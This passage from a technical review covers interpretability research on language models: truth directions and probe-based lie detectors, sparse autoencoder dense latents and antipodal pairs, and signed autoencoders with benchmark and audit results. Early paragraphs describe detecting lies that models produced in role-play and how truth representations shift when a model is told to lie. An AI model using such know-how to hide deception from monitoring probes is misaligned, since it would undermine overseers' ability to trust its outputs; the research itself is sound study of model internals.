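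The second direction probably represents a different quantity rather than a missing half of truth. In the table, t_P has a plus sign whenever the sentence pairs Riga with Latvia, whether or not it contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might represent such a "close association" separately from truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found one direction in Llama-2 for whether the statement was true, another for whether it would be true without the "not", and a third for whether it contained "not".

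Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from t_G and a direction for negation. The detector classified statements on new topics with 94 per cent accuracy, about the same as logistic regression. On clear-cut lies and honest answers that the model had produced in role-play, it was 95 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single axis found without training a classifier ranked a true statement above a false one about 94 per cent of the time. A trained probe on the same activations reached 99 per cent, so the axis missed some of the information about truth. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that when a model was told to lie, its true–false direction became perpendicular to its direction when answering honestly in the middle layers, and nearly opposite to it in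 later layers. This may be because later layers represent the answer the model is about to give more than the truth of the statement.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Bürger and colleagues fitted an equation that by construction gives true and false statements opposite signs, so it cannot test whether the model represents them as opposites. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models on true and false statements and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Difference-in-means probes often confidently classified these added statements as true or false.

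The researchers then trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to do the same for false statements. The probes' directions were not opposite, as they would be if both used one line. The pair had an average effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a shared line and 2 perpendicular directions.

This result is stronger than it may seem, because probes of this kind tend to look opposed even when the underlying features are not. In the perpendicular example, true statements are at (2, 0), false ones at (0, 2) and the rest at (0, 0). The average true statement minus the average of the other two groups is (2, −1), and the same difference for false statements is (−1, 2). These two differences have a cosine of −0.8, although the features have a cosine of 0. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained classifiers rather than subtracting averages, and a classifier's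 direction also depends on noise and on how the groups overlap.

The invented names are a bigger problem. A model may represent "Staakess" as unfamiliar, which could move the statement off the line for reasons unrelated to truth. A better control would use statements about familiar things that involve facts the model could not have learned, such as the result of a particular coin toss.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models just before the word that would make a statement true or false. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The effect was 0.155 for difference in means, 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.439 for their own true-versus-rest probe. Marks and Tegmark had found that difference in means did best in most of their tests, but they intervened after a complete statement and measured whether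 the model classified it as true or false.

For clear factual statements, the evidence favours a signed truth axis and a separate direction for association. Representing statements that the model cannot judge takes at least one more dimension, so a score near zero on the truth axis does not reliably indicate that the model has no opinion.

### Expected reward and the sign of a subtraction

Researchers have also looked for value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward a system can expect from its current position. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" that predict this quantity while a model reasons through a problem. It also identifies "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells discussed earlier, that predict how much better or worse than expected each step turns out.

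Expected reward does not need a neutral point. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, it runs from 0 to 1, so a one-directional scale is the simplest description. A probe that divides high values from low ones creates a midpoint that the model may not use. The prediction error has a natural zero, so the model could plausibly represent it on a signed axis, but a pair of neurons, one for positive errors and one for negative errors, would predict it equally well. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing each neuron's activation on steps that raise the model's expected reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

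In subtraction, language models seem to handle the sign of the answer separately from its size. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that when the answer is negative, models often give the right digits but leave out the minus sign, for example answering 5 instead of −5 to 3 − 8. Probes could still predict from the models' internal activations whether the result should be negative. These mistakes fit separate codes for sign and size better than a single position on a signed line, where small errors should turn −5 into −4 or −6 rather than 5.

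However, written numbers also separate sign from magnitude, because the minus sign comes before the digits. The model could hold −5 as one signed value and drop the minus sign only when it writes the answer. A probe that sorts results into positive and negative cannot show whether it does. Researchers would need to include subtractions that equal zero and check whether the activations move steadily along one line as the answer goes from −9 to 9.

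## Opposite pairs among the latents of standard autoencoders

A probe finds an axis partly because the researcher supplies examples of both poles. An SAE is trained without labels, so any opposite pairs among its latents come from the model's activations or from the way the SAE is trained. Such pairs are common among the few latents that are active very often and rare among the rest. These frequently active latents reconstruct something real in the model, but there is much less evidence that the model treats paired latents as opposites.

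### Latents that are active too often

Training pushes each SAE latent to activate rarely, but SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that an SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, has about 100 to 125 dense latents out of 16,384, or less than 1 per cent.

Dense latents are hard to label, and some researchers regard them as a flaw. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents can be misleading, because it doesn't penalize an SAE for a few uninterpretable latents that are active much of the time. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. The post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes changing the training penalty to discourage dense latents. A commenter objected that these latents might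 be directions in a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

### The antipodality score

To measure how closely a latent is matched by an opposite, Sun and colleagues compare both the direction it reads and the direction it writes with those of every other latent. If eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the antipodality score is

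sᵢ = the highest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

These invented numbers show how the product behaves.

| Latent j compared with latent i | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes the opposite direction | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| Writes the opposite direction but reads an unrelated one | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Near-duplicate | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

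A score above 0.9, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in magnitude, is far above chance. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, according to *Feature Geometry*, and a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in that space would give scores below 0.01.

As the third row of the table shows, the score cannot distinguish opposites from near-duplicates, because two negative cosines give the same product as two positive ones. Sun and colleagues therefore found the cosine of largest magnitude, positive or negative, between each latent and any other. Scores approached 1 only where the encoder and decoder cosines were both close to −1, so the high scores came from opposites. The second latent in a near-duplicate pair would also add nothing to the reconstruction.

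Scores rose steeply with how often a latent was active. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30 per cent of tokens. The pattern held for JumpReLU SAEs on layers 16 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and for TopK SAEs on layer 25 of that model and layer 11 of GPT-2. Some dense latents have no opposite. At layer 25 of Gemma, 21 dense latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter, and their scores vary widely.

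*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, adds that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token, like f₊ and f₋.

Dorrell's theory of SAEs with an L1 penalty accounts for several of these details. The bias settles at the median, so neither latent in a pair can be active more than half the time, which matches the upper limit of 50 per cent in real SAEs. Dorrell also derived that two latents are always enough, even when the data include an outlying cluster of very high values. In a test with two-dimensional data arranged in a cross, a dictionary with room for 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have different penalties, so the theory explains them only approximately.

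### Removing the dense subspace

The main evidence against dense latents being a quirk of training is the retraining experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have learned new ones if training itself tended to produce them.

Removing any subspace takes away some information, so the researchers also trained a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. It still learned many dense latents. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In ordinary training, the number of dense latents levelled off early, so longer training does not remove them.

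This is strong evidence that the dense activity is in the model, and it supports the commenter's objection to training such latents away. The evidence for the individual lines within the subspace is weaker. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points found much the same subspace but different latents within it. Suppose a model has two dense quantities, a and b, that vary independently along perpendicular directions, with bell curves of equal width. An SAE could use one pair of latents for a and another for b, or one pair for a + b and another for a − b, with the same average penalty and reconstruction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions.

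The experiment also cannot show whether the model itself divides a line in two. Removing the line removes both halves, so the result would be the same for a signed quantity, a quantity that is never negative, or two unrelated features in superposition. Sun and colleagues describe a pair as the SAE's way of representing one line with two latents, and Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear when an SAE's latents can be positive or negative.

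Some dense latents represent quantities with no natural opposite. Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. They ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each token's activations onto a latent's decoder direction, keeping the values that the SAE would set to zero. A latent counted as tracking position if these values had an absolute rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance. One paragraph-tracking latent in layer 5 was unaffected by line breaks that the researchers had added only for formatting, so it seems to follow real changes of paragraph. If a latent for distance from the start of the text belongs to a pair, as most dense latents do, the pair is a real example of the hypothetical "late" and "early" features described earlier.

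### A pair that affects the model's confidence

The best candidate for a signed quantity is the pair in layer 25 whose combined activation tracks the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few possible next tokens.

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final residual-stream vector by a matrix called the unembedding. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any score. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured the share of each latent's encoder direction that lay within them. This share exceeded 0.2 for only 0.4 per cent of latents. Three-quarters of those latents were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of all dense latents in the SAE. The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* also links dense latents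 to a subspace of the unembedding and to the directions along which the model's activations vary most.

A direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero can still affect the output through normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual-stream vector by its length. A large component in such a direction makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the other components. This brings the token scores closer together and raises the entropy of the output.

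The researchers tested this on 10,000 tokens of web text. For each latent with a large share of its encoder direction in the ignored subspace, they fixed the component along its decoder direction at the SAE's bias value. Some of these latents changed entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen ones, while others had almost no effect. Latent 14325, whose opposite is latent 13748, had the largest effect. Removing this pair lowered entropy, but much less when the researchers held the normalization factor fixed. The model therefore uses the line this pair shares to adjust its confidence, mostly through normalization.

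Whether the model uses the line as a signed quantity depends on where the SAE's zero falls. The table gives the length of the whole vector when its component along the line is m + x and the rest of the vector has length 10. Here m is the SAE's bias value and x is the pair's signed coefficient.

| Bias value | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| m = 0 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

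With m = 10, the two signs of x have opposite effects on the vector's length and so on entropy, although nothing special happens at x = 0. With m = 0, both signs lengthen the vector equally, so the normalization would depend on the size of x but not its sign, much as an idealized complex cell responds equally to light and dark. The strong correlation with entropy favours something like m = 10 if the combined activation is one latent's activation minus the other's. The removal experiment does not distinguish the two cases, because it removes both signs at once. Researchers could settle the question by raising and then lowering the coefficient and measuring entropy each time.

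### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found pairs in which each latent stays active over a long run of tokens. The active latent often switches when the text changes topic, but the topics differ from one text to another. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 behaved this way.

| Text about | Latent 7541 active on | Latent 2009 active on |
|---|---|---|
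| A casino | facts about the casino | the search for a buyer |
| Aid to refugees | healthcare | a press conference |

Sun and colleagues call such latents context-binding. They suggest that the model uses the direction like a register, to keep track of which of the current text's main ideas is active.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, the researchers had Gemma 2 2B continue passages of at least 400 tokens. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the phrases in the passage that had activated the first latent or those that had activated the second, or whether this was unclear. The researchers then removed the pair's component from the activations, added a push towards one latent at twice its earlier strength in the passage, and generated a new continuation. They counted how often a changed judgement, or flip, went in the intended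 direction. If the pushes had no consistent effect, about half the flips would go that way.

Flips were correct 81.5 per cent of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5 per cent of the time for another in layer 12. In the casino text, pushing towards latent 7541 produced a paragraph about who owned the casino, while pushing towards latent 2009 produced one about a company looking for a buyer.

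The researchers also replaced the example phrases with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge rated 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when it used phrases from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent unclear when it used phrases from other texts. Written explanations of the latents showed a similar pattern. One explanation of latent 7541 based on a single text mentioned the *Beautiful Creatures* books, while one based on several texts mentioned only lists of related items.

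The flips are good evidence that these directions influence which topic the model writes about. The rise in unclear judgements is weaker evidence that the poles change meaning, because a continuation about a casino will not look much like phrases about children's mental health even if a latent has the same abstract role in both texts. In the table above, for example, latent 7541 could represent background facts and latent 2009 what the people involved are saying or trying to do. Sun and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents with well-established meanings would show how many unclear judgements come from changing the text alone.

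If the meanings do change, a merged coefficient would still be useful within one text, where it would show which of two topics is active, but no single label could describe its poles across texts. For example, a label for latent 7541 based only on the casino text would be wrong for almost all other texts.

We have little reason to expect the other dense latents to represent opposites that we can name. In one pair from layer 2, one latent is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and its partner is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Another pair reconstructs most of the direction along which the activations vary most, but nobody has found a clear meaning for it. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

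### Opposite meanings and opposite directions

A study posted on the forum LessWrong started with latents that have opposite meanings and checked whether they point in opposite directions. It used SAEs from Gemma Scope, the collection that Sun and colleagues also used. The researchers searched the automatically written labels of latents in layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B for 20 pairs of opposite concepts, such as happiness and sadness. When several latents matched a concept, they compared every combination.

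The cosines between latents for opposite concepts averaged about the same as those of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions. They would be close to −1 if opposite concepts shared a line. As a check on the method, the researchers compared each latent's encoder direction with its own decoder direction. These should be similar, and their cosines averaged 0.72 to 0.76.

They also added or subtracted the "happy" and "sad" directions in layer 20 while the model answered the question "How are you?" GPT-4o judged the mood of 20 replies for each combination.

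| Change to the activations | Happy replies | Sad replies | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add happy | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Add sad | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Subtract happy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Subtract sad | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Add both | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Add sad, subtract happy | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Add happy, subtract sad | 11 | 1 | 8 |

Subtracting "happy" produced two sad replies, while adding "sad" produced eight. Subtracting one direction is therefore not equivalent to adding the other, as it would be if the two were opposite ends of one line. Adding one while subtracting the other worked better than adding one alone, but each combination had 20 replies, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

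These results are compatible with the evidence for a sentiment axis. The "happy" and "sad" latents could share one component and differ only in the sign of another, like the one-sided sentiment features v + s and v − s in the previous section. If the two components are perpendicular and equally long, the latents have a cosine of 0, yet subtracting one latent from the other recovers the signed axis. A cosine near zero therefore rules out an antipodal pair, but not a signed axis between the latents.

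The researchers also searched the whole dictionary for the pairs of decoder directions that were closest to opposite. The latents in these pairs had largely unrelated labels.

| Layer | Cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases and titles | questions about measurements and conversions |
| 10 | −0.96 | sports injuries | celestial bodies |
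| 10 | −0.92 | cooking and recipes | baseball games and players |
| 20 | −0.99 | the beginning of a text | technical and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.98 | proper nouns | structured data |

Going by their labels, these look like unrelated features that share a line to save space. But many of the latents are probably dense, since density and antipodality are strongly associated, and a short label often describes a dense latent poorly. A context-binding latent could be labelled "sports injuries" because it tracked that topic in the few texts the labelling model saw. Checking how often each latent is active would be an easy way to tell which explanation is more likely. Unreliable labels could also have affected the comparison of opposite concepts, since the researchers chose those latents by label too. In their blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues also rarely found an opposition they could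 name.

Close opposites were also rare in the search. At layer 10, the tenth most opposite pair had a cosine of −0.92, so only 20 of the 16,384 latents, or about 0.1 per cent, had a partner at least that opposite. At layer 20, the tenth pair had a cosine of −0.96. Sparse latents make up nearly all of the dictionary, so very few of them can have a close opposite. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, by contrast, antipodal pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. Either Gemma rarely represents sparse features in exactly opposite directions, or the SAE does not recover the directions accurately enough to show it. In both cases, using cosines to find opposite concepts in this dictionary would miss most of them, and many of the pairs found would be dense latents with unreliable labels.

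## Experiments with autoencoders that allow negative values

A standard SAE needs two latents to represent a signed quantity because its latents can't go negative, so we can't tell from its dictionary whether one would have been enough. If antipodal pairs are usually the two halves of signed quantities, an SAE that allows negative values should combine each pair into one latent whose positive and negative values have opposite meanings. In experiments since 2025, such latents used both signs and often reconstructed activations well, but their positive and negative values seldom had opposite meanings.

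### Signed coefficients in early sparse coding

The original form of sparse coding allowed negative values. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns:

patch = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

Training adjusted the patterns φ and the coefficients a to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including |a| and log(1 + a²), which give the same value for a and −a. One pattern could therefore serve, with a positive or negative coefficient, for both a bright stripe on a dark background and a dark stripe on a bright one. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most patterns became small stripes, each at a particular angle and scale, much like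 the receptive fields of simple cells.

A real simple cell responds to only one of these two stripes. *Positive sparse coding of natural images* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2013) describes this as a problem for the classical theory.

Hoyer (2002), in *Non-negative sparse coding*, gives another reason to exclude negative values, but it gives little support for doing so in SAEs. Hoyer argues that if a code can subtract features, they can cancel each other out, which does not fit the intuitive idea of building a whole from its parts. Hoyer's method prevents this by requiring the data, patterns and coefficients all to be non-negative. An SAE restricts only its activations. Its decoder directions can contain negative numbers, so latents with opposite directions can still cancel.

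### How AbsTopK follows from sparse coding

Zhu and colleagues started from the classical problem and asked which assumption makes SAEs one-sided. For a fixed dictionary D, sparse coding looks for the list of activations z that minimizes

½|h − (Dz + c)|² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty on activity and λ is its weight. A common method for solving this, proximal gradient descent, repeats two steps. The first changes z to reduce the reconstruction error, giving a provisional list u. The second replaces u with the list v that minimizes

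½|v − u|² + λR(v)

which balances staying close to u against the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues took a single round of this method, starting from z = 0. The provisional list is then Dᵀh plus a fixed offset. Replacing Dᵀ and the offset with trainable values E and b gives u = Eh + b, the input to an SAE's activation function. The second step is the activation function, and the choice of penalty determines which function is used.

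Suppose the penalty is λ for each active latent. Setting an entry u to zero adds ½u² to the objective, because it moves v away from u, while keeping the entry adds λ. Keeping it is therefore better when |u| is above √(2λ). This rule treats positive and negative entries alike, and it becomes JumpReLU only if we also require activations to be nonnegative. With the same requirement, a penalty proportional to the size of the activations gives a ReLU shifted by λ, and a cap of K active latents gives TopK. AbsTopK keeps the cap but drops the requirement, so it selects the K entries with the largest absolute values and leaves their signs unchanged.

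The table applies each rule to five invented inputs, with λ = 1 and K = 2.

| Activation function | u = 5 | u = 2 | u = 0.5 | u = −1 | u = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ReLU | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted ReLU, both signs | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| JumpReLU, both signs | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| AbsTopK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

### Benchmark results for AbsTopK

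Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and K was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. The researchers set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand to vary sparsity, which may have disadvantaged that method.

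They then ran six tests from a standard benchmark for SAEs. The scores below are averages over the eight layers, and higher is better.

| Test | What a high score means | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | the SAE can remove hazardous biology knowledge and spare other knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Absorption | specific features do not disappear into other latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |
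| Spurious correlation removal | switching off a few latents corrects a biased classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | switching off one topic's latents harms only the probe for that topic | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 |
| RAVEL | changing one fact about a thing leaves other facts intact | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Sparse probing | a few latents are enough to classify texts | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |

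AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. Its lead in four of the tests was only 0.01 to 0.03, and the researchers published these scores without error ranges.

The clearest advantages were in spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Wieciech and colleagues left both tests out of their own study because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. Spurious correlation removal may also favour signed latents for reasons unrelated to how well they match the model's concepts. In one version, a classifier learns from biographies of male professors and female nurses, and the experimenters then switch off latents related to gender. If one signed latent carries both "male" and "female", switching it off removes both, while a one-sided SAE would need two latents switched off.

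In a seventh test, Zhu and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B towards safer answers. They compared the SAEs with a difference-in-means direction, which requires labelled examples. HarmBench measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. These are averages over four layers:

| Steering method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
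| None | 18.0 | 64.8 |
| TopK | 73.8 | 62.0 |
| JumpReLU | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| AbsTopK | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| Difference in means | 75.9 | 63.5 |

AbsTopK did about as well as difference in means and better than the other SAEs, mainly because it did less damage to general knowledge. But the test pushes the model in only one direction, so it doesn't show what the other sign of a latent means.

### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

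Gated SAEs avoid the weakened activations that an L1 penalty causes. They calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and penalize only the first calculation. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE, which Wieciech and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds a negative side. Each latent has one direction d, which it uses for both reading and writing, and computes t = d · (h − c). Leaving out its offsets, the simplest version is

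a = gt when |t| > θ, and a = 0 otherwise

The latent is inactive in the dead zone between −θ and θ. With θ = 2 and g = 1, an input of 3 adds 3d to the reconstruction, an input of −5 adds −5d, and inputs of 1 and −1 add nothing. The threshold determines whether the latent is active but does not reduce its strength. Unlike AbsTopK, this design lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

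The first version had a separate threshold and gain for each sign. Wieciech and colleagues showed that the two thresholds are equivalent to a single threshold with a shifted offset, and that separate gains made almost no difference. But the design needs an extra training term to learn when the gate should open. Without it, about 98 per cent of the latents were never active.

If a share p of H features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs pH/2 latents for those features and (1 − p)H for the rest, so its width is H(1 − p/2). A one-sided latent stores a direction of 2,048 numbers, and a signed latent stores at most three more. The signed dictionary therefore stores fewer numbers in total once p exceeds 6/2,051, or about 0.3 per cent.

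Nobody knows p for a real model. Wieciech and colleagues found that, depending on the model, the site and the width, between 4 and 77 per cent of latents fired often enough with both signs to calibrate each sign separately. They caution that this is not an estimate of p, because a latent that carries two unrelated features also uses both signs. In their AbsTopK SAEs for MLP outputs and the residual stream, every latent used both signs. Probably not every feature in a model has an opposite, so a latent's use of both signs is weak evidence that it represents a signed quantity.

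The width formula worked well on synthetic data made entirely of signed quantities. Wieciech and colleagues combined 128 such quantities in vectors of 512 numbers. Each quantity was present 5 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those values were positive.

| SAE | Latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, one-sided | 128 | 0.01298 |
| Gated, one-sided | 256 | 0.00996 |
| Sign-aware | 128 | 0.00996 |

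The smaller one-sided SAE lost nearly all information about the size of negative values, while the other two estimated both signs accurately.

### Half as many latents on real activations

Wieciech and colleagues then tested the method on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In a middle layer of each model, they recorded the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. They compared a signed SAE of 16,384 latents with one-sided Gated SAEs of 32,768 and 16,384 latents, with about 64 latents active per token in each. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reconstructs, and a dead latent never becomes active. Each entry gives the signed SAE's result minus the one-sided SAE's, with changes in dead latents in percentage points. A positive change in R² or a negative change in dead latents means the signed SAE did better on that measure.

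| Model and site | R², against 32,768 latents | Dead latents, against 32,768 | R², against 16,384 latents | Dead latents, against 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP output | +0.016 | −73.5 | +0.017 | −47.6 |
| Pythia, attention output | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3, MLP output | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 |
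| SmolLM3, attention output | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 |

The signed SAE reconstructed MLP outputs better than a one-sided SAE with twice as many latents. It did slightly worse on both attention outputs and on SmolLM3's residual stream, where the one-sided SAE of equal size also beat it on both measures. With more active latents, the signed SAE's deficit on SmolLM3's attention output grew to as much as 0.025. A signed SAE with 32,768 latents became unstable on SmolLM3's residual stream, and some runs reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training prevented this.

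On Pythia's MLP output, the signed SAE had nearly twice as many working latents as either one-sided SAE. Almost all of its 16,384 latents were in use. About 74 per cent of the larger one-sided SAE's latents were dead, as were 48 per cent of the smaller one's, which left about 8,600 in use in each. Some of the signed SAE's advantage could therefore come from having fewer dead latents rather than from combining pairs, so the comparison does not show that one signed latent replaced two working one-sided latents.

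A signed dictionary also has an advantage over a one-sided dictionary of the same size, however the model represents concepts, because each latent can write in two directions. But other design details evidently matter as much as the sign. On Pythia's MLP output, with 32,768 latents each, the signed AbsTopK had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the one-sided Gated SAE and 0.74 for the sign-aware one.

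Accurate reconstruction shows that a dictionary's directions describe the activations well. It does not show that the two features on one direction are opposites, because an SAE can reconstruct two unrelated features just as well if they point in opposite directions and never occur together. Wieciech and colleagues calculated how much a single latent loses by carrying two such features of equal weight. If the features have a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative, the best shared direction misses a share

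(1 + c)/2

of their combined energy (squared length). The loss is zero for c = −1, 10 per cent for c = −0.8 and half for perpendicular features. Training therefore favours combining features that point in opposite directions, whatever they mean.

### Recovering known pairs

Even when opposite pairs exist, a signed SAE may fail to give each pair its own latent. Wieciech and colleagues placed 16 antipodal pairs of features in two dimensions and trained signed SAEs with 16 latents. They counted a pair as recovered if one latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with the pair's line and the latent's sign showed which member of the pair was present.

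When two or more pairs were active at once, the SAEs recovered fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs, although the best latent for a pair still had a correlation of about 0.55 with the pair's true signed value. The researchers therefore claim the result of one latent per pair only for data with a single active pair, and do not claim that it extends to realistic models.

Crowding probably contributed more to the failure than the number of active pairs did. With sixteen lines in a plane, neighboring lines are only about 11 degrees apart on average, and many different combinations of two pairs add up to the same point. In the earlier synthetic test, about six signed quantities were present at a time, but in 512 dimensions, and the signed SAE estimated them accurately. Real models have thousands of dimensions but probably many more features, so neither test establishes how well a signed SAE would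 recover pairs in a real model.

### The man/woman latent and the blinded audit

The best example of a signed latent with opposite meanings comes from Zhu and colleagues. They wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except that one said "man" and the other said "woman". One sentence began "The man who had traveled across". Their slides for a 2026 conference show three of these pairs, and in all three, latent 15741 of an AbsTopK SAE was positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

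This shows that one latent can distinguish the two words by its sign, but three sentence pairs with the same two words provide little more evidence than one pair. Some latents would pass part of the test by chance. In an SAE like the one for Gemma, with 230 of 36,864 latents active on each token, one or two latents would be active on both words even if the active latents were chosen at random, and half of those would have opposite signs on the two words. A latent for gender should also separate "king" from "queen" and "boy" from "girl", and stay near zero on "person".

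Wieciech and colleagues measured how common such oppositions are. They sampled 150 signed latents that used both signs, 25 from each site in the two models. For each latent, they collected 12 passages from each pole, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. They highlighted the token that activated the latent but removed the activation's sign and strength. Two leading language models then independently described the two sets of passages and classified them as opposites, related but not opposite, unrelated, or unclear.

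The judges also saw several kinds of control without knowing which were which:

| Passages compared | Number of items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two poles of a sign-aware latent | 150 | 64% |
| Poles taken from two different latents at random | 30 | 65% |
| Two poles of an AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents of a one-sided Gated SAE | 30 | 63% |

The judges reached a consensus on 135 sign-aware latents and found a clear opposition in only 2 of them (1.5 per cent). One of the two, in Pythia's residual stream, separated plural nouns for concrete, countable things from abstract ones. The judges found no clear oppositions in random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clear oppositions were also rare for AbsTopK and for the pairs of one-sided latents.

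Both judges correctly labelled all four clear examples of opposition that the researchers had included as a check. They were less reliable on real latents. When both sets of passages came from the same pole, they judged the sets related in only 75 per cent of cases, so they probably missed some relationships between poles too. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most important limitation is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both poles in only 36 per cent of the latents. Many of the others might contain an opposition that nobody could name from 12 passages. But even if both clear oppositions were among the interpretable latents, they would make up only about 4 per cent of these.

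The audit does not contradict the man/woman example, because Zhu and colleagues showed that a latent with opposite meanings can exist, and the audit estimated how often a latent chosen without regard to its meaning has them. The two studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues allowed up to four times as many active latents per token, so the rate could be higher in their SAEs. Until someone runs a blinded audit on those SAEs, the man/woman latent is only limited evidence that signed latents in general have opposite meanings.

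Wieciech and colleagues describe a latent in Pythia's attention output that was positive in a passage about a group campaigning for education reform and negative in one about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. They call this example the motivating case for signed latents, but the two topics are not opposites, and the researchers warn that they selected such examples without blinding.

### Pushing a latent in both directions

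The poles had opposite effects on the model's output, although they rarely had opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues tested 146 of the sampled sign-aware latents, changing one latent at a time in 12 new passages where it was active. They set the latent to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and measured how each value changed the log-probability of every possible next token.

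To compare the two extremes, they calculated the correlation between the changes each produced in the output, then reversed the sign to get a score. A score of 1 means the negative extreme suppresses exactly the tokens that the positive one promotes, in the same proportions. A negative score means both extremes tend to change the output in the same way.

| Change to the activations | Score |
|---|---|
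| One sign-aware latent, up or down | 0.83 on average, and 0.52 to 0.97 across sites |
| One AbsTopK latent, up or down | 0.83 to 0.99 |
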